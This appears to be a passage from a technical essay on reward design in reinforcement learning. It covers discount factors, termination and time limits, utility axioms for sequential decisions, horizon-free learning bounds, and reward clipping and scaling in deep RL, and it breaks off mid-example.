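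In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the positive version on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must not fall over. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. A good result on such a task can therefore come largely from the sign of the reward.

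The positive version fails if the agent should finish quickly. In one example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. With illustrative rewards of 0.30 and 0.48 for these two moves and γ = 0.99, the expert's path is worth 0.77. An agent that steps back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing earns nothing for the backward step but collects the first reward twice, for a total of 1.06. In tests with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, the positive reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. The negative version can instead make agents end episodes early on tasks that call for survival.

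They fix this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state. The discriminator scores that state according to whether the expert's episodes end there, so the value of ending an episode no longer defaults to 0. The resulting agent learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

### Time limits

Most training episodes also stop at a time limit, often 1,000 steps. If the algorithm treats this as an ordinary termination, it assumes no reward would have followed. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for staying upright and γ = 0.99. A stable posture is worth 100 if the task continues, but only 1 if the time limit ends the episode after one more step. An agent that can't observe the time remaining is trained on both values for the same posture and learns an inaccurate average.

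*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should observe how much time remains. Given this information, a Hopper agent learned to dive forward at the last moment to gain distance. If the limit exists only to vary the training experience, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the final state, as though the episode had continued. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

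Current software treats termination and truncation differently. *rl-triton* (2026) describes fast code for calculating learning targets. The code uses a value of 0 after a termination and an estimated continuation value after a truncation, which is when a time limit ends the episode. If the estimates are accurate, truncation doesn't make the reward interval matter, because the estimate includes the shifted rewards that would have followed.

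### Moving the interval without changing behaviour

To shift rewards from 0–1 to −1–0 without changing behaviour, a designer must also shift the value of ending an episode. The general method is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. At γ = 0.99, setting Φ to 100 everywhere subtracts 1 from every reward, since 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1.

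Shaping preserves the best policies in tasks that never end. For tasks that do end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the shaping term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and that setting Φ to 0 in every terminal state is enough to ensure this. In that case, 100 is subtracted from the last reward, instead of 1. For the two levers, stopping the machine is then worth 0.9 − 100 = −99.1, compared with −70 for pulling left forever, so the agent pulls left again.

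Designers can also tune the value of an ending, as Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) do in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, every loop between two states loses a little total reward, but a discounting agent loops forever because finishing yields a lower discounted return. At γ = 0.99, giving the terminal state any value above about 1.01 makes the agent finish. So whenever an episode or a life can end, the position of the reward interval, not just its width, helps determine how much the agent will sacrifice to avoid or reach an ending.

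## Does rationality require a discount factor?

Rationality doesn't require a discount factor. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are about gambles and don't involve time, so an agent can satisfy all four without discounting. Arguments that a rational agent must discount add assumptions about time, and in one influential version, the added assumption is a bound on utility.

### Reasons for discounting

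The most common reason for discounting is convenience, since bounded rewards and a γ below 1 give a finite sum. This doesn't favour any particular γ below 1. A lower γ can also make learning from limited data more reliable. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats γ as a regulariser, which stops a learner from fitting the noise in its data. Used this way, γ is a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the goal.

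In some problems discounting is part of the environment, because the process may stop at any step. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of someone shutting down a robot and of an engine failing in bad weather. If the chance of stopping is 1 per cent at every step, γ is 0.99, and an engineer can measure it. But a constant γ misstates the risk if that chance depends on what the agent does, as when hard driving wears out the engine.

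Money also has a time value, because it can earn interest. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, or about 1.01 per cent a step. People may also want good things sooner, which economists call pure time preference. This is a matter of taste, so a designer need not share it. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* objects that calling impatience just a preference doesn't explain why it is so general, and lists several economists who tried to derive impatience from more basic axioms.

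### Koopmans's stationarity axiom

The best known of these economists is Koopmans, whose *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) considers programs, which are infinite sequences of consumption, one entry per period, with no randomness. If two programs have the same consumption in the first period, his stationarity axiom requires the agent to rank them as it would if that period were deleted and the later ones moved one period earlier. The reversal over $100 and $110 that hyperbolic discounting produces violates stationarity, because deleting thirty identical days changes the preference.

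Constant discounting follows if consumption in one period also doesn't affect the value of consumption in another. The utility U of a program is then u(x₁) + W, where u(x₁) is the utility of the first period and W depends only on the rest. By stationarity, W must rank the remainders of programs exactly as U ranks whole programs. Since both are sums over periods, W can differ from U only by a positive factor γ and a constant, which can be absorbed into u. Applying this again to each remainder gives

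U = u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

The argument so far allows γ to be 1 or more. Continuity rules this out by requiring programs that are close in every period to have close utilities. If γ were 1 or more, raising u by a thousandth in every period would add an infinite amount to U. Koopmans's own theorem is more general. It doesn't require utility to be a sum, and it establishes impatience for certain broad classes of programs.

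### What the reward hypothesis needs

A reinforcement learner faces uncertainty as well as delay. Bowling and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms alone give it a kind of reward function. Each reward is a change in utility, as in Armstrong's conversion of utilities into rewards, and the sum needs no discount. But computing such a reward can require remembering the entire past. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, preferences must satisfy a further condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, offer alternative conditions of different strengths, and the table compares two of them with those of Bowling and colleagues and of Pitis.

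| Work | Condition added | Utility of one step followed by a future of utility u |
|---|---|---|
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | r + m × u, with m any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | r + u |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | r + γ × u, with γ from 0 to 1 |
| Pitis | Three axioms about plans | r + Γ × (expected u), with Γ positive and discounting in the long run |

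The values of r, m, γ and Γ can differ from step to step in every row, so none of these conditions yields a single constant γ.

Memorylessness means that the agent can ignore a shared past when it compares futures. If it prefers future L to future M, it must also prefer step t followed by L to step t followed by M, and the same must hold for gambles over futures. Since utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, the utility of "t, then L" must be m times the utility of L, plus r, for some positive number m and constant r. Here r is the reward for the step, and m scales the value of everything after it.

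Additivity is stronger than memorylessness and makes every m equal to 1. Suppose route A is worth 2 on its own and route B is worth 1, and after either route the agent does a job worth 10 or a job worth 5. Under additivity, the agent must prefer A followed by the better job to B followed by the worse one. Memorylessness alone allows the opposite preference. If m is 0.1 for route A and 1 for route B, the totals are 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and 1 + 1 × 5 = 6. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh restore discounting by changing the world while keeping the preferences fixed. They raise each step's probability of ending the process from T to 1 − γ(1 − T).

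Bowling and colleagues' axiom specifies how much a delay shrinks the difference in value between two histories. Suppose step t has a reward of 1 and γ(t) = 0.9, and histories A and B are worth 10 and 0. Then "t, then A" is worth 10 and "t, then B" is worth 1, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 9. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. One gives "t, then A" with probability 1/1.9 and B otherwise, and the other gives "t, then B" with probability 1/1.9 and A otherwise. Both are worth about 5.26. A designer can also work out γ(t) from an agent's preferences. If doing t once is worth 1 and doing it twice in a row is worth 1.9, then γ(t) is 0.9.

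The upper limit of 1 on γ(t) is part of the axiom, not a result. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if this limit is removed and γ(t) is positive, and to additivity if γ(t) = 1 at every step. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the discounted sum, γ(t) = 1 at every step gives total or average reward, and an occasional 0 marks the end of an episode.

These five axioms therefore allow both bounded and unbounded utility. Utility is bounded if rewards are bounded and every γ(t) is at most 0.99. But if γ(t) is 1 for some step with a reward of 1, repeating that step can make utility arbitrarily large, and the agent still satisfies the axioms.

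Some reasonable goals violate the added axiom. Suppose a robot should take a different action in each of two rooms, and it doesn't matter which action it takes in which room. The right action in the second room then depends on what the robot did in the first, and no γ(t) can represent that dependence. The usual remedy is to add the earlier action to the state.

### Pitis's cliff

Pitis gives an example of sensible preferences that a single constant γ can't represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever, in one direction, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Its designer assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path forever, 50 to staying on the high path and 0 to staying on the middle one. From the middle path, jumping down immediately is worth 80, and taking one more step before jumping is worth 70. From the high path, jumping at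 every opportunity is worth 70, and taking one more step on the high path first is worth 60.

With a constant γ, these last four numbers determine the rewards for staying put. The reward for a step on the high path, plus γ × 70, must equal 60, so it is 60 − 70γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the middle path is 70 − 80γ. At γ = 0.9 the rewards are −3 and −2, so staying on the high path forever is worth −30 and staying on the middle path forever is worth −20, but the designer prefers the high path. The middle path is worth 10 more at every γ below 1, because its reward is higher by 10(1 − γ) at each step and the discounted sum divides that difference by 1 − γ.

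The example works if the factor on the future can vary with the move. Pitis gives one set of values that reproduces all the designer's numbers:

| Move | Reward | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |

Staying high forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and staying low is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

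Pitis proves that, for any constant γ below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the best policy optimal and gives it its true utility in every state. The −3 and −2 above come from that function. It misvalues only inferior policies, so its errors matter when the agent can't follow the best one. A designer who used these rewards to decide where to put an agent that cannot jump would choose the middle path, with a utility of 0, over the high path, with a utility of 50. The designer could avoid such errors and keep γ constant by letting the rewards depend on more of the history, but the reward function would be more complicated.

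### Discount factors above 1

Pitis defines preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from there. These preferences must not depend on the date or on earlier events. Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity are the usual conditions of expected utility theory, restated for strict preference. Asymmetry means that if the agent prefers A to B, it doesn't prefer B to A. Negative transitivity means that if it prefers neither A to B nor B to C, it doesn't prefer A to C.

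The remaining three axioms are about acting over time. The agent is indifferent between policies that would produce identical behaviour and results (irrelevance of unrealisable actions). Its ranking of plans for what to do after an action is the same before and after it chooses that action (dynamic consistency). As n grows, the utility of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of following the first policy forever (horizon continuity).

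The first six axioms give the formula in the table of conditions, by the same argument as for memorylessness, and allow Γ to be any positive number. Only horizon continuity requires discounting, and only in the long run. In Pitis's slippery version of the cliff, each attempt to stay on the high path has an even chance of ending in a slide to the middle one, and Γ for a high step is 1.2. If the agent follows the policy worth 80 after a slip, the utility X of trying to stay high satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80). This gives X = 182.5, even though individual histories can have arbitrarily high utility.

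Richard Meyer, in 1976, and Larry Epstein, in 1983, derived nearly the same formula but concluded that the factor can't exceed 1. Pitis traces the difference to their assumption that utility is bounded over all possible streams of states and actions. Suppose the factor for some action is 1.2, and two continuations differ in utility by 1. Putting the action in front of both makes the difference 1.2, and putting it there fifty times makes it about 9,100. With enough repetitions, the difference exceeds any bound. A factor of exactly 1 also violates the bound if the action has a non-zero reward, since each repetition adds that reward again. Here discounting follows from bounded utility, the reverse of the usual order in reinforcement learning.

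Pitis replies that the agent may never be able to repeat the action fifty times. A chess player can't keep opening with the same pawn move, so there is no reason to require a preference about a game in which they do. This is a good reply for an agent in a known environment, but it is much weaker for AIXI, whose prior gives some weight to an environment in which the agent never slips. With a discount factor of 1.2 and positive rewards, that environment would make the expected value infinite.

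Interest in variable factors hasn't faded, and *AdaGamma* (2026) develops discounting that depends on the agent's state.

### Blackwell optimality

The best policy can depend on γ. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two five-step loops that both lead back to the choice. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on its first step, the right loop gives 2 on its fifth, and all other rewards are 0. The discounted return is 1/(1 − γ⁵) for always going left and 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) for always going right, so right is better when 2γ⁴ > 1, or when γ is above about 0.841.

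| γ | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 |

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal from every state for every discount factor γ from some critical value up to 1. Here "always right" is Blackwell optimal, with a critical value of about 0.841. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. Four years later Richard Smallwood showed that, under the same condition, the range of γ divides into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout.

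Dewanto and Gallagher explain the pattern by expanding the discounted return for γ close to 1. The return is approximately the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a bias term that reflects how early the rewards arrive. The left loop averages 0.2 a step with a bias of 0.4, so its return at γ = 0.99 is about 20 + 0.4. The right loop averages 0.4 with a bias of −0.8, so its return is about 40 − 0.8. As γ approaches 1, the first term dominates, so a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest average reward and, among policies that tie on that average, the highest bias.

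In a finite environment, a bounded utility with γ above the critical factor has the same best policy as this undiscounted standard. But the critical factor depends on how long actions take to produce reward. If the right loop's reward came 100 steps after the left one's, in loops of equal length, the critical factor would be about 0.993. An agent that doesn't know its environment can't tell whether its γ is high enough.

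### Tasks that never end

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues object to discounting in continuing tasks, which don't divide into episodes. Their examples include routing internet traffic and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

The objection starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one whose discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. An agent that can store a separate action for each state can always follow such a policy. A large problem needs function approximation, in which a formula with limited capacity, such as a neural network, covers all states. The agent can then follow only some policies, which may not include an optimal one. One of these policies may be better in some states and another in others, so the definition doesn't identify a best one.

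Suppose an agent's network can't distinguish two rooms, so it must always go left or always go right. Going left gives a reward of 1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2, and going right gives the opposite. Whatever the agent does, there is a 55 per cent chance that the next room is room 1. At γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Value in room 1 | Value in room 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
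| Always left | 5.95 | 4.95 | 0.55 |
| Always right | 4.05 | 5.05 | 0.45 |

Left is better in room 1 and right is better in room 2, so neither policy is better in both.

To get one number per policy, the designer can take a weighted average of the state values, but Naik and colleagues criticise each choice of weights. Weighting by where the agent starts gives too much importance to states that it may never see again. Weighting by how often the policy visits each state means that γ has no effect on how policies rank. In the two rooms, the weighted value of always going left is 0.55 × 5.95 + 0.45 × 4.95 = 5.5, which is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. The same relation holds for every policy and every γ, so the designer is maximising average reward. Any other fixed weighting gives the agent a different problem, and someone has to tell it the weights.

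Raising γ towards 1 solves the two-room case, since left is better in both rooms at γ = 0.99. But Naik and colleagues note that most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1, and that nobody knows the critical discount factor in advance. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", claims more than their argument shows. Maximising the expected discounted return from a given starting point is an optimisation problem, and it ranks any two policies. AIXI faces this problem, starting from an empty history. Naik and colleagues don't deny that such an objective exists, but they argue that it is the wrong one for an agent with a long life. This objection is weaker when the process has a real 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, because the early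 steps then make up most of the agent's life.

Limited capacity creates a conflict over time, even though constant discounting is time-consistent for an agent that can follow any policy. If the two-room agent starts in room 2 with γ = 0.9, the better of its two policies is "always go right". Whenever it is later in room 1, it would do better by switching to "always go left".

Average-reward algorithms avoid γ by estimating the average reward and subtracting it from each reward. On the right loop, where the average is 0.4, the adjusted rewards are −0.4 four times and then +1.6. They add up to 0 on each lap, so the values the agent uses to compare states stay finite. Naik and colleagues credit Anton Schwartz with the first reinforcement learning algorithm of this kind, in 1993, and mention a simple later one, RVI Q-learning, which has been proved to converge. They also list unfinished work,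 including methods that learn from several steps at once and methods that learn about one policy while following another.

Average reward gives each policy a single number only if the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts. If some mistakes are irreversible, the average can differ between starting states, and each of two policies can again be better than the other in some states.

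Average reward also fails Pitis's horizon continuity. If an agent follows a good policy for n steps and a bad one from then on, its average is typically that of the bad policy, however large n is. Bowling and colleagues can include average reward because they compare policies by running totals, and they prove that the running total of a policy with a higher average always becomes larger eventually and stays larger. Since running totals leave some policies unranked, their approach has no utility function over infinite histories.

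## What do bounded-reward assumptions do in the theory of learning?

Bounded-reward assumptions mostly set the scale on which theorems measure error. Learning theorists study how much experience an agent needs before its return is close to the best possible, and "close" has no meaning without a scale. A shortfall of 0.1 is serious if returns range from 0 to 1 but negligible if they range from 0 to 1,000.

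### What a learning guarantee promises

Suppose a task has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. A sample-complexity bound gives a number of episodes after which, with high probability, the learner has a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. A regret bound limits the learner's total shortfall from the best expected return over K episodes, including those spent exploring.

Suppose the regret after K episodes is at most √(SAK). With S = 10 states and A = 2 actions, the regret after 2,000 episodes is at most √(20 × 2,000) = 200, or 0.1 per episode. If the learner picks one of its 2,000 policies at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is also at most 0.1. A guarantee that the learner finds a good policy doesn't in general bound its regret, because it can collect very little reward while learning.

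If a lever gives rewards between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 1.84 × (R/ε)² pulls are enough to estimate its average reward to within ε, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of pulls therefore depends only on the ratio of R to ε. For R = 1 and ε = 0.1 it is 185. For R = 1,000 and the same ε it is 184 million, but if ε rises to 100 it is 185 again. For this reason Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, define the permitted error as ε times the largest possible return, and then set that largest return to 1 without loss of generality. This rescaling leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

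### Two ways to normalise a task of 1,000 steps

Theorists have two common ways of keeping the return between 0 and 1. Under reward uniformity, each reward in an H-step episode is between 0 and 1/H, which is 0.001 when H = 1,000. Under bounded total reward, the rewards are non-negative and their sum is at most 1 on every history, so a single step may have a reward of 1.

For an episode of 1,000 steps, the first assumption limits the reward at each step to 0.001, while the second limits only the total reward to 1. A robot that receives 0.001 for every step it stays upright satisfies both, but a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit satisfies only the second. Reducing the exit reward to 0.001 would make the maze satisfy the first, but then even an agent that never moves is within 0.001 of the best return, so every agent meets a guarantee with ε = 0.1. Coming within 10 per cent of the exit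 reward now requires ε = 0.0001, which is 1,000 times smaller. If the number of episodes grows as 1/ε², the guarantee requires a million times as many. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) gives the general loss from this conversion as a factor of H in regret and H² in sample complexity, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

So reward uniformity does more than choose a unit. It leaves out tasks with rare, large rewards, which many people consider the hard ones.

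### Are long tasks harder to learn?

By 2018, theorists had sample-complexity bounds that hardly depended on task length. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal pointed out that the technical assumptions behind those bounds might have hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove without them that longer tasks need more episodes. Later papers report this as a conjecture that learning takes at least SAH/ε² episodes when total reward is at most 1.

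The natural comparison is a contextual bandit, a one-step task in which the agent sees a state, acts and receives a reward. Learning it takes about SA/ε² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms, as all such figures below do. With 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 episodes. If the conjecture were true, a 1,000-step task would take 2 million.

Zanette and Brunskill (2019), in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge*, gave a partial answer. If no episode can return more than G, the main term in their algorithm's regret bound is G√(SAK), which doesn't contain H, and the algorithm doesn't need G as an input. But the remaining terms grow faster than H². For the task of 1,000 steps with G = 1, they come to about 2 billion. Since an agent can't lose more than 1 per episode, the bound is no tighter than this trivial limit for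 about the first 2 billion episodes.

Wang and others refuted the conjecture in 2020 with a method whose sample complexity grows only with a power of log H. They built a finite set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible task, and reused the same episodes to evaluate every policy in the set. The set is so large that the method takes exponential time. Zhang, Ji and Du then found an efficient algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation. It estimates the transition probabilities from experience and encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. Its regret is about √(SAK) + S²A, ignoring logarithmic factors.

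### Why length costs so little

A longer episode gives the agent more chances to make mistakes, but also more data. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) outline the usual calculation in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. If the agent has tried an action N times in some state, its error in estimating the next state's average value is about √(V/N), where V is the variance of that value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these errors over all steps is at most √(sum of V) × √(sum of 1/N).

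Within one episode, the expected variances add up to no more than the variance of the total reward. Because that total is between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4 however many steps the episode has, so the first sum is at most about K/4 over K episodes.

In the second sum, each state-action pair contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows logarithmically. There are KH steps, so the sum is at most about SA × ln(KH), and the regret is of order √(SAK × ln(KH)). With 10,000 episodes, ln(KH) is about 16 for tasks of 1,000 steps and 23 for tasks of a million steps.

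Removing this logarithm took several more papers. Li and colleagues did it first, using discounted versions of the task to connect long episodes to policies that don't depend on the time step, but the number of episodes they need is exponential in the number of states. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, made it polynomial by having the agent first collect enough visits to each state-action pair. If the agent visits a pair 100 million times in this first stage and 10 billion times by the end, the second sum gains only ln(100), or about 4.6. If every episode contained a thousand times as many visits, both counts would grow by the same factor and their ratio would still be 100.

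A second logarithm arises because the value of a state depends on the time left. Suppose waiting pays 0.0005 per step and leaving pays 0.5 once, with no reward afterward. Over 1,000 steps, the best policy waits 999 times and then leaves, for a total of 0.9995, while always waiting or leaving at once earns 0.5. With a different value function at each step, one set of estimated transition probabilities has to be accurate for all 1,000. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that these values can only fall as time runs out. With 10 states, rounding each value down to a multiple of 0.01 leaves at most 1,001 different value functions, even if H is a billion. Plain rounding can inflate the variance, so they treat values near the average separately.

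The table gives the number of episodes for 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1. It includes *Horizon-Free Learning for Markov Decision Processes and Games* (Li and Yang, 2023), which requires only that the expected total reward be bounded.

| Result | Episodes | In the example | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectured minimum | SAH/ε² | 2 million for H = 1,000 | proportional |
| Wang and others, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | 1.6 billion | logarithmic |
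| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | 4,000 | logarithmic |
| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | 10¹⁸, if the exponent is S | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | 800 billion | none |
| Li and Yang | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | 80 billion | none |
| Zhou and colleagues | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | 8 billion | none |
| Proven minimum | SA/ε² | 2,000 | none |

Zhou and colleagues' bound is the first that doesn't depend on H and whose main term matches the minimum, apart from logarithms of other quantities. In the example, its other term is far larger, so the 2020 guarantee of about 4,000 × ln H episodes is better until H has more than 800,000 digits. These later papers matter because they settle a question of principle, but they don't yet help an engineer with a task of ordinary length.

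The results cover tasks with few enough states to list. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, extend this work to learned models of the environment. They fit the model by maximum likelihood, then plan optimistically within it. Their bounds resemble those for contextual bandits, although a factor of ln H remains when the set of candidate models is continuous. They conjecture that a more careful analysis would remove it.

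### Where the horizon really counts

All of these results assume that an action has the same effects at every step. If the effects can change from step to step, the agent has H times as much to learn. According to the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the minimum number of sampled transitions is then about SAH⁴/ε², for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step.

Three of the four factors of H come from how error and data are measured, and the fourth reflects a real difficulty. The return can reach H, so a 10 per cent error means ε = 0.1H, which cancels two factors. Each episode supplies H transitions, so counting episodes instead of transitions cancels a third.

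A similar calculation applies to discounted tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the minimum number of samples as about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) when a simulator lets the learner try any action in any state. At γ = 0.99, with 10 states, 2 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 2 billion samples. But the return can reach 100, so an error of 10 per cent of the maximum is ε = 10, which requires only 200,000 samples. That is 2,000 blocks of 100 steps (the effective horizon), the same number as for the contextual bandit.

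### Rewards with no known limit

Requiring the total reward to be at most 1 on every history is restrictive even for tasks that look harmless. Li and Yang point out that an agent could then collect a reward of more than 0.5 from the same state and action only once per episode. Random noise in the rewards can also push a total above 1. In Li and Yang's survival game, an agent earns 0.5 each time it takes an action that has a 50% chance of killing it. The expected total is at most 1, but over 1,000 steps a very lucky agent could collect 500. A theorist would have to divide the rewards by 500 to bound every total by 1, but could bound the expected total by 1 without rescaling them.

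When rewards have no upper limit, theorists usually limit how often extreme values occur by assuming that the average of |reward|^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2. With α = 2, this means the variance is finite. Prizes of 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ, as in the St. Petersburg game, violate the assumption for every such α. Prizes of 1.5ⁿ with the same probabilities have an average of 3 and an infinite variance, and they satisfy the assumption for α up to about 1.7.

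In *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a regret of order T^(1/α) over T episodes for such tasks, even if an adversary chooses the distributions of the losses. They credit Zhuang and Sui (2021) with the corresponding result for fixed distributions. Over a million episodes, T^(1/α) is 1,000 for α = 2, 10,000 for α = 1.5 and about 285,000 for α = 1.1. As α approaches 1, the regret grows almost as fast as the number of episodes, so the agent hardly learns. The main difficulty is that one extreme value can badly distort an average, so their algorithm skips losses that are too large and corrects for the resulting bias.

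Dynamic programming, which computes values from a known model, handles unbounded rewards differently, using a weighted norm. Each state s gets a positive weight w(s), and rewards in that state may be as large as R × w(s). If the expected weight of the next state is never more than κ times the current weight, and γκ is below 1, the value of state s is at most R × w(s)/(1 − γκ). This extends the bound R/(1 − γ) by letting the reward ceiling differ between states. For the agent whose rewards grew by 2 per cent a step, κ is 1.02, so γκ is above 1 at γ = 0.99. The method then gives no bound, because the discounted sum of those rewards is infinite.

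The condition applies to averages, so individual histories can still have enormous returns. Suppose an agent's reward at each step equals its stake, which triples with probability 1/3 and otherwise drops to zero. The expected stake never changes, so at γ = 0.99 the expected return is 100 times the initial stake. But while the stake keeps tripling, each discounted reward is 2.97 times the one before, so the return can be arbitrarily large.

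Utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite, as in Pitis's slippery cliff example. Both remedies restrict the environment, so a universal agent such as AIXI can't use them.

In many applications the rewards are bounded but nobody knows the bound. Chen and Zhang (2024) give stock trading as an example in *Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* and observe that nearly all earlier theory assumed a known range. Their algorithm keeps a threshold of twice the largest loss it has seen. After a loss of 3, the threshold is 6. If a loss of 10 follows, the algorithm records it as 6 and raises the threshold to 20. For tasks with several states, not knowing the range raises the regret bound by a factor of about the square root of the number of states, or 3.2 with 10 states.

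If the losses are restated in cents instead of dollars, the thresholds become 100 times larger and the algorithm makes each choice with the same probability as before. Its regret is also 100 times larger, but only because the unit is smaller. A ceiling of 1 in a theorem is likewise a choice of unit. A game and a hospital can both have returns between 0 and 1, and a shortfall of 0.1 is then a tenth of the range in each, but the two shortfalls aren't equally bad.

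## What happens when rewards are clipped or rescaled in deep reinforcement learning?

Dividing every reward by the largest possible return does not change which policy is best, but it can affect whether a neural network learns at all. A network that learns a game well when a hit scores 1 point may fail when the same hit scores 1,000. Engineers therefore shrink the numbers their networks learn from, but some of their methods, such as clipping, can change which policy is best.

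The usual test bed is a set of 57 Atari 2600 video games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores run from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Researchers want one algorithm to learn all of these games with the same settings.

| Remedy | What it changes | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
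| Multiplying every reward by one positive constant | The unit of reward | No, if reward is the whole objective |
| Normalising the network's targets | The unit and zero point of the network's output | No |
| Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 | The relative sizes of rewards | Yes |
| Squashing values with a curve | The quantity the network averages | Yes, if outcomes are random |

### Why the size of the numbers matters

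A value network estimates the discounted return from the current state. After each step, the algorithm sets a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the network's estimate for the next state. It then adjusts every weight to bring the estimate closer to the target. Each weight changes by a fixed step size, times the error (the target minus the estimate), times the effect of that weight on the output.

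In a tiny network, the output might be w × v × x, where x is the input, v is a weight in the first layer and w is a weight in the last. The effect of v on the output is w × x, so the adjustment to v is proportional to w times the error. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, w has to grow tenfold, and the errors grow tenfold too. The adjustments to v become 100 times larger, even though v didn't need to change.

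In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out that when the targets double, the updates to the lower layers quadruple "for no clear reason". Large updates can move a deep network into a region where its errors are high, and a step size small enough to prevent this in one game may be far too small for another. A designer can't simply choose a divisor for each game's rewards in advance, because returns grow as the agent improves.

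Multiplying rewards by a constant can also change the best policy if the objective contains anything besides reward. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by favouring more random choices of action. For a single choice with a bonus of weight α, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the action's reward. With α = 0.01, an agent choosing between rewards of 0 and 1 almost always chooses the 1. If the designer divides both rewards by 1,000, the agent chooses the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time.

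The scale of the reward is arbitrary when an agent learns its reward function from people's judgements, as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The method uses the learned reward only to compare one stretch of behaviour with another, so any multiple of it would fit the judgements equally well. The researchers rescaled the reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 and noted that they could instead have adjusted the learning rates and the entropy bonus.

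### Clipping rewards

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the first version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. During training, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. For whole-number rewards, this is the same as clipping to the interval from −1 to 1. It limited the size of the errors, which made it easier to use one learning rate for several games. But an agent trained this way can't tell a large reward from a small one, as the researchers acknowledged. In testing, they used the real game scores.

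Suppose a maze game gives 10 points for a pellet and 1,600 for a ghost. An agent has time to either eat thirty pellets, or eat ten pellets and chase one ghost.

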